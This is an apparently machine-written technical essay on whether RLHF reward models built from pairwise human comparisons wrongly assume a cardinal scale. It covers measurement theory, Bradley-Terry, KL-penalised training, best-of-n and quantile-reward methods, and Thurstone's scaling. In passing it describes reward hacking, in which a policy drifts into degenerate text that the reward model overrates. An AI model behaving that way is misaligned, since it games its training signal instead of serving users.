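# Do reward models assume a numerical scale of value that comparisons cannot justify?

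## Measurement scales and how a reward model gets its numbers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly large language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Its central part is a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that is higher for responses people would prefer. To build the reward model, developers show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response they prefer in each pair, and fit the model to many such comparisons. They then train the language model to produce responses that get high numbers. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the method's origins through philosophy, economics, psychology and control theory. They list the idea that all human preferences can be quantified as one of the assumptions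 it inherited.

Comparisons are attractive because they are easy to make. Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that a human evaluator cannot give a paragraph of text a meaningful score but can reliably say that one response is better than another. The later training step still needs scores, and it averages them, so a gain on one response can make up for a loss on another. Whether scores derived from comparisons can justifiably be averaged depends on what kind of scale they form.

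### Three kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members argued for seven years without agreeing. One held that any law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until somebody explained what it meant to add sensations. The committee's test case was a loudness scale from Harvard. Stevens, one of the psychologists behind that scale, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He proposed that measurement is the assignment of numerals to things according to a rule, and that the interesting question is which kind of measurement a given rule produces. The answer depends on how far one can change the numbers without losing the information they represent.

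Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. The first three runners get the numbers 1, 2 and 3, but 1, 10 and 50 would work just as well, because the numbers record only the order in which the runners finished. Any change that keeps the order (a monotone transformation) is allowed. The places don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. Stevens's own example was the hardness of minerals, and he thought most of the scales psychologists used in practice were ordinal.

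Celsius temperature forms an interval scale, which economists call cardinal. The only changes allowed on such a scale are affine transformations, which multiply every reading by a positive factor and add a constant. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32. These transformations preserve comparisons between gaps, so 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are evenly spaced, and so are their Fahrenheit equivalents, 50, 68 and 86. They do not preserve ratios between readings. Twenty degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as ten, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, which have a different ratio.

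Length is measured on a ratio scale. Zero means no length and only the unit is arbitrary, so a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. The statistician Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, uses rigid rods to show where this structure comes from. Laying two rods side by side shows which is longer, which gives only an order. Laying rods end to end and finding a third rod that matches the pair gives a physical counterpart to addition, which rules out most of the numberings that the order alone permits. Each such restriction on the numbers has to be justified by something people can do or observe.

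### Responses A, B and C

Suppose a user asks how to get a wine stain out of a shirt. Response A is useless, B is plain but sound, and C is excellent. People tend to prefer C to B and B to A. One reward model scores A, B and C as 0, 2 and 3, and another scores them as 0, 1 and 3, so both rank them correctly.

Suppose a steady language model always gives response B, while an erratic one gives A half the time and C half the time. On the first set of scores, the steady model averages 2 and the erratic one 1.5, so the steady model is better. On the second set, the steady model averages 1 and the erratic one still averages 1.5, so the erratic model is better, even though both sets rank the responses in the same order.

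An affine transformation could not reverse the comparison in this way. Multiplying the first set by ten and adding five gives (5, 25, 35), and B's 25 is still above the average of A and C, which is 20. The two sets differ by a monotone transformation that is not affine. Both put A at 0 and C at 3, so an affine transformation between them would need a factor of one and a shift of zero, which would leave B unchanged. The ratio of the A-to-B gap to the B-to-C gap also differs, from two to one on the first scale to one to two on the second. Stevens made the general point with medians and means. The middle item of a list stays in the middle under any order-preserving change (B is the median response on either scale), but an item at the mean stays at the mean only under changes as restricted as the affine ones. Comparing averages therefore requires an interval scale.

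Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this. Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores, often with useful results, and he saw little good in banning the practice. But he warned that such means are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal, which is the trouble with B. Statisticians have criticized Stevens's categories. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who rely on them overlook the classical criticisms and several decades of progress in data analysis. Hand reports that the most common objection is that statistical procedures make assumptions about how data are distributed, not about scale type, and that anyone can do arithmetic on any numbers.

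Hand separates two aims. When we want numbers to represent relations that hold in the world, Stevens's restrictions apply, but when we only want to predict, a number can be useful without representing anything. An engineer can argue that reward models serve the second aim, so their scores need not represent the strength of anybody's preference as long as the resulting language model is good. Much practice does rest on something like this. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert says that practitioners mostly pursue RLHF to raise performance on particular skills, with little attention to how well the model is calibrated to particular values. The defence is fair, but Hand also warns that a stand-in variable may be well defined and precise and still distort the goal once somebody uses it for control, as with school league tables and research assessment exercises. This hazard applies to reward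 models because developers use them almost entirely for control.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Rawat traces the standard pipeline to work by Ouyang and colleagues in 2022, which built on earlier experiments with summaries and other text. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on a small set of good example answers. The result is the starting policy. "Policy" here means the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. For the wine stain, it gives some probability to each of A, B and C.

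To collect comparisons, annotators see two responses and pick one, often on a graded form that lets them record how much better it is. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on current practice, describes a five-point form that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point form without a tie that Anthropic used for early versions of its model Claude. Lambert says almost everyone then reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward model, which removes the difference between "much better" and "slightly better". Some teams also collect ratings of single responses, such as four out of five, and store them separately.

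The third step turns these records into numbers by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the reward of response A. The model assumes that

P(B chosen over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A))).

The log-odds of choosing B over A equal B's reward minus A's. A difference of zero gives even odds, and as the difference grows, the probability of choosing B rises towards one along an S-shaped curve, the logistic function. The probability depends only on this difference, so we can predict from any scoring of the wine-stain responses how often people will choose one over another.

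| Comparison | Scores (0, 2, 3) | Scores (0, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| B chosen over A | 88% | 73% |
| C chosen over B | 73% | 88% |
| C chosen over A | 95% | 95% |

Here the two scales give different observable predictions. Both predict the same winner in each pairing and the same rate at which C beats A, but the first predicts that people will tell B from A more easily than C from B, and the second predicts the opposite.

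Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each record the model pays a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability that it gave to the choice the annotator actually made, and training lowers the average penalty. Say 100 people compare A with B and 88 choose B. A gap of 2 between the rewards then costs 0.367 per record and a gap of 1 costs 0.433, so the fit favours the larger gap. If only 73 choose B, the costs are 0.667 and 0.583, and the smaller gap wins. When a share p of people choose B, the penalty is lowest at a gap of log(p / (1 − p)). Twelve dissenters in a hundred produce a gap of about 2, and twenty-seven produce a gap of about 1. (A real reward model is a neural network and keeps no tally for each pair, so it estimates any one gap partly from what it has learned on other pairs.)

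Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the penalty, because both depend only on the differences between rewards. The scores (0, 2, 3), (100, 102, 103) and (−7, −5, −4) therefore fit the data equally well. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. This means we cannot learn from their comparisons whether a good answer about wine stains deserves a higher reward than a good answer about tax law.

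Rawat gives an example in which a manager decides whether to keep or replace an engine, and the mileage, low or high, serves as the prompt. The true reward for keeping the engine is 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high, and the reward for replacing it is −0.5 in both cases. Rawat computes the policy that training would yield from these rewards, then infers a set of rewards from that policy. The inferred rewards preserve the difference between keeping and replacing the engine, 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high, but not the original values. The inferred reward for keeping the engine is about 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high, so a reader who compared the two would wrongly conclude that keeping the engine is better at high mileage than at low.

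Within one prompt, adding the same constant to every reward is the only change to the rewards that leaves a Bradley-Terry model's predictions the same. Doubling (0, 2, 3) to (0, 4, 6) raises the predicted share choosing B over A from 88% to 98%. The scale therefore has an arbitrary zero and a fixed unit, unlike Celsius, whose unit is also arbitrary. The historian of economics Lenfant notes in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement* that a long recent history of utility measurement mentions this type of scale only once, in passing. Reward models have made it more important. The assumed logistic curve fixes the unit, and a different curve would turn the same 88% into a different gap between rewards.

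In the last step the developers freeze the reward model and train the policy to raise its expected reward, meaning the average of r over the responses that the policy would produce. They subtract a charge for moving away from the starting policy:

expected reward − λ × (KL divergence from the starting policy).

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the developers set λ, the weight of the penalty for moving. Rawat explains that without this penalty, the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates and drifts into degenerate text with high scores, a failure known as reward hacking. The exact solution for the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

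Under that formula, training multiplies the odds of B against A by e raised to the gap between their rewards divided by λ. With λ at 1, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and a gap of 1 multiplies them by about 2.7. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt multiplies every response's probability by the same factor, which cancels in the rescaling, so the shift that the comparisons left open is harmless here too. The unit does not matter much by itself either, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, which developers choose anyway. But no choice of λ will turn (0, 2, 3) into (0, 1, 3), so the ratio of the gaps does affect the trained model.

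Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts the exact solution above into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy on the comparisons in a single stage. This method still assumes a numerical scale, because the policy's own probabilities now encode the reward differences and the logistic curve still determines their size.

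### Where the gaps come from

Annotators report an order, but training maximises an average, which depends on the size of the gaps between responses. Something other than the order must supply those gaps. Suppose C is better than B and B is better than A. B is better than a coin flip between A and C if and only if the step from A to B is larger than the step from B to C, and no number of sincere reports of the order can settle which step is larger.

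In the standard pipeline, the gaps between reward scores come from people disagreeing with each other or changing their own answers. If everyone always chose B over A, the logistic curve would have no disagreement to convert into a gap. When a minority of choices favor A, the fit sets the gap by the size of that minority, and a smaller minority gives a larger gap. Nobody disputes that the resulting scores predict choices fairly well when the curve is about right. The dispute is over whether they also measure how much better B is, as the averaging step assumes.

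Sometimes engineers openly convert comparisons into numbers. In *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards*, Ju, Hei and colleagues (2024) start from the economists' idea that people rank options without computing a value for each, and conclude that a learning system may not need cardinal rewards either. Their program plays Atari games, and a fixed rule is used in place of an expert to pick the better of two playthroughs. In Pong the better score wins, with a few provisions for ties. They then treat each comparison as a match, give each playthrough an Elo rating, as in chess, and use the rating as the reward. Elo's formula is the Bradley-Terry formula in other units, with a 400-point lead meaning odds of ten to one. The method therefore starts with an order but still ends with a cardinal reward. In one test on Pong, they varied a constant that stretches or shrinks all the ratings together. This changed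 how fast and how stably the program learned, but the runs settled in the same range of 2,100 to 2,400 time steps, and Ju and colleagues conclude that the constant does not alter the strategy learned. That is about what one would expect from a change of unit. But the test covered only one game, and stretching all the gaps equally does not test whether their relative sizes were right.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility in economics

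Economists argued over this question about utility, their measure of how much a person values something, long before reward models existed. Ivan Moscati's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists*, from Bocconi University, disputes the standard account, in which economists treated utility as a cardinal quantity from about 1870 to 1910, and then Vilfredo Pareto around 1900 and John Hicks in 1939 persuaded the profession that a ranking was enough. A ranking is enough to predict what a shopper buys with a fixed budget, because the prediction depends on which basket the shopper prefers and not by how much, so any monotone transformation of the utilities gives the same result. Hicks and R. G. D. Allen also argued in 1934 that utility had no sensible unit. Cardinal utility came back in the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived an interval scale from choices among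 gambles. Moscati (2013) finds that cardinal utility in the modern sense, fixed up to an affine transformation, entered economics between 1909 and 1944, while the ordinal view was winning. It grew out of Pareto's question of whether a person can rank transitions, for example by saying that going from A to B is a bigger improvement than going from B to C. The wine-stain example lacks this information, and in 1936 Franz Alt gave axioms under which such rankings determine an interval scale. Paul Samuelson and William Baumol were hostile to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory at first, though Samuelson later accepted it. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe mainstream economists as having been reluctant to accept cardinal utility ever since.

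For reward models, people have offered five main views of where the gaps come from, or of whether there are any.

- Only the ranking matters, and a sound training method should give the same result whichever order-preserving numbers it starts from.
- How often people choose one response over another reveals how much better it is, an idea that the Bradley-Terry model shares with older theories of choice in psychology and economics.
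- Preferences over gambles fix the scale, because by von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem a person who chooses consistently among lotteries has utilities that are settled up to an affine transformation.
- Strength of preference is a separate fact about people that choices between two responses do not contain, so someone has to ask for it, for instance by finding out what a person would pay to swap one response for the other.
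- Some values share no common scale, and where they conflict there may be no true number for a reward model to learn.

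## The view that only the ranking matters

Suppose a developer could train a language model to give the best available response to every prompt. Asked about the wine stain, it would always answer with C. No other policy has a higher average reward on the scores (0, 2, 3), because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The same is true of (0, 1, 3) and any other scale with C on top. The gaps between scores therefore make no difference to the trained model, and a developer with this goal can treat them as a by-product of the fitting method, even if the Bradley-Terry formula estimates them incorrectly.

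This view also has a practical appeal, because the order of a reward model's scores is easier to trust than the gaps between them. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that a reward model fitted to pairwise choices may be reliable about which response is better but biased about how much better, and that the magnitudes of its scores are sensitive to any shift away from its training data. If they are right, a method that ignores the gaps loses very little.

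### Drawing several responses and keeping the best

Best-of-n leaves the starting model unchanged. The developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equally often, C scores highest and A lowest, and n is 4. The developer returns A only when all four draws are A, which happens in 1 case out of 81 (1.2%). The draws contain no C in 16 cases, and B is returned in 15 of these (18.5% of the total). C is returned in the other 65 cases (80.2%). Only the order of the scores affects these results, so scoring A, B and C as (0, 2, 3), (0, 1, 3) or (0, 1, 1000) gives the same percentages.

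*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves the general result. The proof converts each score into its position among all the scores the model's responses could get, a number from 0 to 1, and shows that the distribution of the winner's position depends only on n. The only effect of a larger n is to move the winner towards the top.

Even without knowing the gaps, we can say that a larger n is better. As n grows, the share of A shrinks, and so does the combined share of A and B, so the average reward rises on every order-preserving scale. This argument assumes that the reward model ranks responses correctly. If it overrates some useless responses, a larger n may select both excellent and useless answers more often. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the useless answers are compared with how good the excellent ones are. *Whether or Where?* evaluates best-of-n by the average true reward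 of the winner, which requires a scale even though the selection does not.

Best-of-n takes a lot of compute because it generates n responses and uses only one. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) train a model to imitate the best-of-n winners, so that it needs to generate only one response. They write down the exact probability that best-of-n gives to each response and train the model towards that distribution. Their objective stays the same under any strictly increasing change to the scores, which they count as an advantage because reinforcement learning is notoriously sensitive to the scale of rewards.

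In one experiment they trained a small model, GPT-2, to write positive movie reviews. They varied the strength of each method and looked for the settings that no other setting beat on both quality and closeness to the starting model. Their method supplied half of those settings. Which of the two established methods did better depended on how they measured quality. When they measured it by how often a review outscored one from the starting model, direct preference optimization supplied 42% of the best settings and standard training with a KL penalty supplied 4%. When they measured it by average reward, the figures were 10% and 33%.

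Developers can also use best-of-n earlier, when they collect the comparisons. They may record the best of several responses as "chosen" and some other response as "rejected", then fit a Bradley-Terry model as usual. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that, with no ties, the fitted reward ranks every pair of responses as the true reward does. The gaps between rewards can still differ from the true ones. In the wine-stain example, suppose the chosen response is the best of four draws and the rejected one is a separate, independent draw. The fitted reward then equals, up to a constant, the log of how much more often a response appears among the chosen than among ordinary draws. The gap from A to B is 2.7 and the gap from B to C is 1.5. With the best of two draws, the gaps are 1.1 and 0.5. The gaps change with the number of draws but not with whether the person choosing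 had (0, 2, 3) or (0, 1, 3) in mind, so here at least they are a by-product.

### Percentiles in place of scores

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea in training. It replaces a response's score with the probability that the response outscores a fresh one from the starting model, counting a tie as half a win. This "calibrated reward" is in effect a percentile. If A, B and C are equally likely, a third of the fresh responses are A, which B beats, and another third are B, which it ties, so B's percentile is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. A gets 1/6 and C gets 5/6.

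Balashankar and colleagues prove that any strictly increasing change to the reward model's scores leaves the percentiles unchanged, because the definition uses scores only to decide which of two responses scores higher. They also prove that, for a model with a continuous range of responses, the percentiles of its own responses spread evenly from 0 to 1 on every prompt and under every reward model. Raw scores lack this regularity. When they scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and plotted the scores against the ranks, the relation varied from prompt to prompt.

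An average of percentiles also has a plain meaning, unlike an average of raw scores. It is the policy's win rate, the chance that its response beats one from the starting model. Maximizing the average percentile minus a KL penalty therefore maximizes the win rate minus the same penalty.

The experiments used a version of Google's PaLM 2, with public comparison data on helpfulness, harmlessness and summaries of Reddit posts. Percentiles were estimated from 100 responses per prompt, which by the paper's error bound puts every percentile for a prompt within about 0.14 of its true value 95% of the time. The judge was a larger PaLM 2 reward model that matched human choices about 77% of the time. At the same distance from the starting model, training on percentiles won more often than competing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as often on summaries.

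Balashankar and colleagues then asked what happens when the developer will use best-of-4 after training. In that case e^(10u) was a better reward than the plain percentile u. With that curve, win rates under best-of-4 were up to 3% higher than the best competitor's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. For best-of-2, e^(5u) was the better choice. For safety, where an attacker may try several times and keep the worst answer, they used −e^(−10u) and gained up to 5%. All these curves start from the same ranking but put very different gaps between the answers. On e^(10u), moving from the 90th percentile to the top raises the reward about 8,000 times as much as moving from the bottom to the 10th. They choose among the curves according to how the developer will use the model.

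Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, chose nearly the same reward for a computational reason. The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective must be divided by a total over all possible responses so that its probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute that total directly for a language model, and estimating it is impractical when rare responses have high rewards. With normally distributed rewards and λ at 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take around 10^40 samples. Their quantile reward is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given one. Because quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total is exactly λ(e^(1/λ) − 1). This gives a known target for how far each response's probability should move, so training becomes a simple regression on single responses instead of pairs.

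They compared this method, QRPO, with three others on two models, Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, and trained 225 models per method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and a variant called SimPO learn from "chosen" and "rejected" labels, while REBEL learns from the raw differences between reward scores. All four methods used the same reward model. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, for each model and training dataset.

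| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRPO (quantiles) | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |
| SimPO (labels) | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| DPO (labels) | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| REBEL (raw differences) | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |

Quantiles did better than raw differences in every column, as we would expect if only the ranking matters. QRPO beat the best label-based method only narrowly for Mistral, and without the length correction it fell behind SimPO there, scoring 46.6% against 49.9% on Magpie-Air. The methods also differ in more than how they use the scores, so the table cannot isolate the effect of discarding the gaps between scores.

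The coding result is more surprising. On LeetCode problems, the reward was the share of tests a program passed. That quantity has a natural zero and unit, so if training should use the size of the differences in any reward, it should do so here. Yet the model trained on quantiles passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for the model trained on labels with DPO, 26.1% for the one trained on raw differences, and 20.9% for the starting model.

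Two other details complicate the case for rankings. For the Magpie-Air results, Matrenok and colleagues estimated each quantile from a single reference response, so the estimate was 1 if the training response scored at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise. Three references were enough for UltraFeedback. QRPO therefore got these results from a very crude version of the ranking. However, they also found that DPO and SimPO produced models biased towards long answers, while QRPO and REBEL did not. The reward model's training had included a correction for length, and Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that reducing its scores to "chosen" and "rejected" lost that correction. A quantile holds more information than a label because it also measures how much of the starting model's output lies between two responses.

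Choi and colleagues rank the responses within the group on which the model is currently training. The usual method, GRPO, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result determines how much training raises or lowers each response's probability. GOPO, their replacement, instead gives the best response +2, the worst −2 and spaces the rest evenly in between. They trained models of three sizes with eight responses per prompt, and GPT-5 judged the outputs. With the largest model, GOPO beat GRPO on summaries in 52% to 61% of comparisons, at every stage and sampling temperature they tested. On chat the range was 46% to 59%, and GRPO did better in 5 of 24 settings. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

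Some of that speed probably comes from larger updates rather than from the use of rankings. Choi and colleagues show that evenly spaced ranks produce larger updates than standardized scores. By their formula, the squared size of the random part of an update is about 1.7 times as large for eight responses. A GRPO run with larger steps would also have moved faster. They suggest that larger updates help explain the quicker convergence, but the experiments don't separate this effect from that of using rankings.

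### What a percentile assumes

Each of these methods ends by averaging numbers, so the sizes of the gaps between those numbers affect the result. The lemma about increasing transformations shows that these sizes no longer come from the reward model's scores, so they must come from somewhere else. For percentiles, they come from the starting model. The gap between two neighbouring responses is half the sum of their starting probabilities, so equal amounts of probability count as equal amounts of value.

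If the starting model gives A, B and C equally often, their percentiles are evenly spaced at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. The steady model, which always gives B, then ties with the erratic one, which gives A half the time and C half the time. The steady model scored higher under (0, 2, 3), and the erratic one scored higher under (0, 1, 3). A different starting model can break the tie.

| Starting shares of A, B, C | Percentiles of A, B, C | Always B | Half A, half C |
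|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.17, 0.50, 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.30, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The advice in A, B and C and its ranking are the same in all three rows. But the steady policy looks better if the starting model mostly gives useless answers, and the erratic policy looks better if it mostly gives excellent ones. It is hard to see why the answers an unfinished model tends to give should determine how much better one way of cleaning a shirt is than another.

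Evenly spaced ranks have a similar effect within a group. Suppose a prompt yields one excellent response and seven ordinary ones that are almost indistinguishable. Under GRPO the excellent response gets about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. GOPO gives the excellent one +2 and spreads the ordinary ones from +1.4 down to −2, so training pushes some of them up and others down. Choi and colleagues present this as a strength because it amplifies small but reliable differences, but it also amplifies noise if the order among the seven is mostly random.

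A defender can reply that the win rate is a good goal, because the average percentile is a probability of winning, people can observe wins, and nobody has to say by how much one response beat another. That is correct, but maximizing the win rate means counting every win the same, which is a judgment about value that doesn't follow from the ranking. If response A went from useless to harmful, say by recommending a bleach that ruins the shirt, it would still rank last and its percentile would still be 1/6. A developer may accept that, and for summaries of Reddit posts it may do little harm.

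Matrenok and colleagues list as a limitation that quantiles reshape the distribution of rewards, and that the new shape may be wrong for some tasks. A developer can get any distribution, including a bell curve, by applying a further function to the quantiles, but the paper leaves the choice of function to future work. Matrenok and colleagues also note that quantiles become less informative once the model has improved far beyond the starting model, because nearly all its responses then have quantiles close to 1. They suggest training in rounds and updating the starting model each time, which also resets the scale.

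### Ranking and the KL penalty

The opening argument was about a policy that always gives the top response. Developers don't usually aim for that, because it invites reward hacking. They train with a KL penalty, which makes the gaps between rewards matter. When A, B and C begin equally likely and λ is 1, the exact solution makes each response's probability proportional to e^reward. The scores (0, 2, 3) give weights of 1, 7.4 and 20.1, while (0, 1, 3) gives 1, 2.7 and 20.1. If only the order mattered, the second pair of columns below would be identical to the first.

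| λ | B, scores (0, 2, 3) | C, scores (0, 2, 3) | B, scores (0, 1, 3) | C, scores (0, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.6% | 44.4% | 29.2% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 70.5% | 11.4% | 84.4% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 98.2% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

At λ = 1, A appears 3.5% of the time on the first scale and 4.2% on the second, while the plain but sound response B appears more than twice as often on the first scale as on the second. The objective subtracts the penalty from the reward, so it weighs every gap in reward against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Changing B's score from 2 to 1 keeps the order but widens the gap between B and C, which justifies a larger penalty for replacing B with C.

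The bottom row of the table supports the ranking view, since a weak penalty makes both policies give C almost every time. Matrenok and colleagues prove a general version for quantile rewards: with a small enough λ, applying any strictly increasing function that stays finite at the top leaves the best policy essentially unchanged. If training runs in rounds, each starting from the previous round's policy and using the same reward, N rounds at λ have the same optimum as one round at λ/N, so four rounds at λ = 1 lead to the bottom row. Weakening the penalty this much also means relying on the reward model's top choice, which the penalty was meant to prevent. Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results with λ at 0.0003, but they consider such weak penalties unsuitable for training a model on many kinds of task at once, and they note that real training stops short of the optimum. In early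 experiments, the logarithm of the quantile did slightly worse than the quantile itself.

Could a developer avoid the problem by training towards best-of-n, which is immune to rescaling? In a sense, yes, since the result would not depend on the reward model's gaps. But any policy that leaves every response possible is also the exact optimum of a KL-penalised objective for some set of rewards, and we can work out which. Best-of-4 on the wine-stain responses is what one would get at λ = 1 from rewards with a gap of 2.7 between A and B and 1.5 between B and C. Amini and colleagues make the connection themselves: their objective has a lower bound that is an ordinary KL-penalised objective, with the logarithm of the percentile as the reward and n − 1 in the role of 1/λ. This need not trouble someone who likes best-of-n because it works. It does trouble the claim that best-of-n makes no trade-offs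 between responses, because its trade-offs are as definite as those of the standard method and simply have a different origin. (Trade-offs between prompts are a further problem.)

### When is a ranking enough?

So far a ranking has been enough for some uses and not for others. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general way to tell when a source of data is enough for a use. They treat the source as a function from the true reward to everything one could observe with unlimited data. The source is ambiguous between rewards that produce the same observations. They also treat a use of the reward as a function, for instance one that returns a trained policy. A use tolerates the source's ambiguity if all the rewards that the source cannot tell apart give the same result.

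A perfect ranking of A, B and C is consistent with both the scores (0, 2, 3) and the scores (0, 1, 3). Always giving the top response leads to the same result with either set of scores, as does best-of-4, but training with a KL penalty at λ = 1 does not, as the table shows. More rankings would not help, because the framework already assumes unlimited data.

Their Theorem 3.2 establishes exactly how much ambiguity the first of these uses allows. A change to the rewards preserves the set of optimal policies if and only if it leaves the same actions best in every state. The theorem covers any situation in which an agent moves between states, takes actions and collects rewards, with chance affecting what happens next. Answering a single prompt is the simplest case, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. In the wine-stain case, the theorem allows more than monotone transformations.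 The scores (2, 0, 3) put the useless response above the sound one but lead to the same optimal policy. A developer who only wants the top response therefore needs to know only which response ranks first, not the whole ranking.

Theorem 3.3 covers policies that choose better actions more often without always choosing the best. Some give each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and others maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. When all responses start out equally likely, a KL penalty is equivalent to such a bonus, so the theorem covers the calculation above. Only two kinds of change to the reward leave these policies the same. The first moves reward between the possible chance outcomes of an action while keeping their average fixed. The second, potential shaping, adds an amount for entering a state and subtracts the same amount for leaving it, adjusted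 for the discount on later rewards, so that the changes cancel over time. With a single response and nothing random afterwards, the first has no effect and the second adds one constant to all the rewards for a prompt. Bradley-Terry predictions also leave only this constant undetermined, while a ranking leaves much more undetermined.

One might still hope that a ranking is enough for choosing the best action, as in the opening argument. Skalse and colleagues show that this fails when chance comes between the action and the result. They find that most kinds of data are good enough for computing an optimal policy in a known environment, and they name error-free comparisons as an exception, because an order is not enough information when outcomes are random. (Comparisons with errors of a particular kind can contain more than an order, as they show separately.)

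Suppose a model can recommend one of two cleaners for a stained shirt, and people rank a spotless shirt above a faint mark and a faint mark above the original stain. Dish soap always leaves a faint mark. A strong solvent leaves the shirt spotless half the time and leaves the stain unchanged the other half. As in the choice between the steady and the erratic model, the ranking and the odds together don't determine which cleaner the model should recommend. Soap is better if the stain, the faint mark and the spotless shirt are worth 0, 2 and 3, and the solvent is better if they are worth 0, 1 and 3.

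A defender of rankings can have people compare the two recommendations instead of the two shirts. The annotators then weigh the risk themselves, and their answer shows which recommendation should rank higher. The opening argument still holds for ordinary chat data, because annotators judge the advice before anybody has tried it. It is weaker for long tasks in which a model acts, waits to see what happens and acts again. If annotators compare finished attempts, chance has already affected the results, and a ranking of the attempts doesn't show how many good results make up for a bad one.

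## The view that choice frequencies reveal strength of preference

People who compare the same two things twice do not always give the same answer. Someone who lifts a 100-gram weight and a 200-gram weight will pick the heavier one every time, but with weights of 100 and 102 grams the answer will change from one attempt to the next. A ranking does not record this inconsistency. Psychologists have long used it to measure how far apart two things are, on the principle that the closer they are, the more often people mix them up.

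In the wine stain example, the principle lets us compare the sizes of the steps between responses, which the ranking alone did not. If people choose B over A 88% of the time and C over B 73% of the time, then the step from A to B is larger than the step from B to C, and the steady model is better than the erratic one. Developers can work this out from data they already collect, without asking anyone how much better one response is than another.

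### A scale built from mistakes

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to estimate the distance between two things on a scale from how often people judge one to be better than the other. One of his examples was the quality of handwriting. He supposed that an observer's impression of a specimen's excellence varies from one occasion to the next, and he called the standard deviation of these impressions the specimen's discriminal dispersion. An observer who compares two specimens picks whichever seems better at that moment.

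A specimen that usually seems a little better will then lose fairly often, and one that usually seems much better will rarely lose. If the impressions follow a normal curve, the exact relation is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

S₁ and S₂ are the specimens' positions on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are their dispersions, and r is the correlation between the two impressions within a single comparison. The choices determine x₁₂, the point on a standard normal curve that has the observed share of choices below it. A share of 88% gives 1.17 and a share of 73% gives 0.61.

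The equation has too many unknowns to solve, because every pair could have its own r. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with different simplifying assumptions. If all pairs share one r, five specimens are enough, because their ten pairs give ten equations with nine unknowns. The simplest version, Case V, assumes that r is zero and all the dispersions are equal, so the distance is 1.41 times x₁₂. Thurstone thought Case V was good enough for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with slightly unequal dispersions to be more useful. Bradley-Terry reward models in effect use Case V with a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

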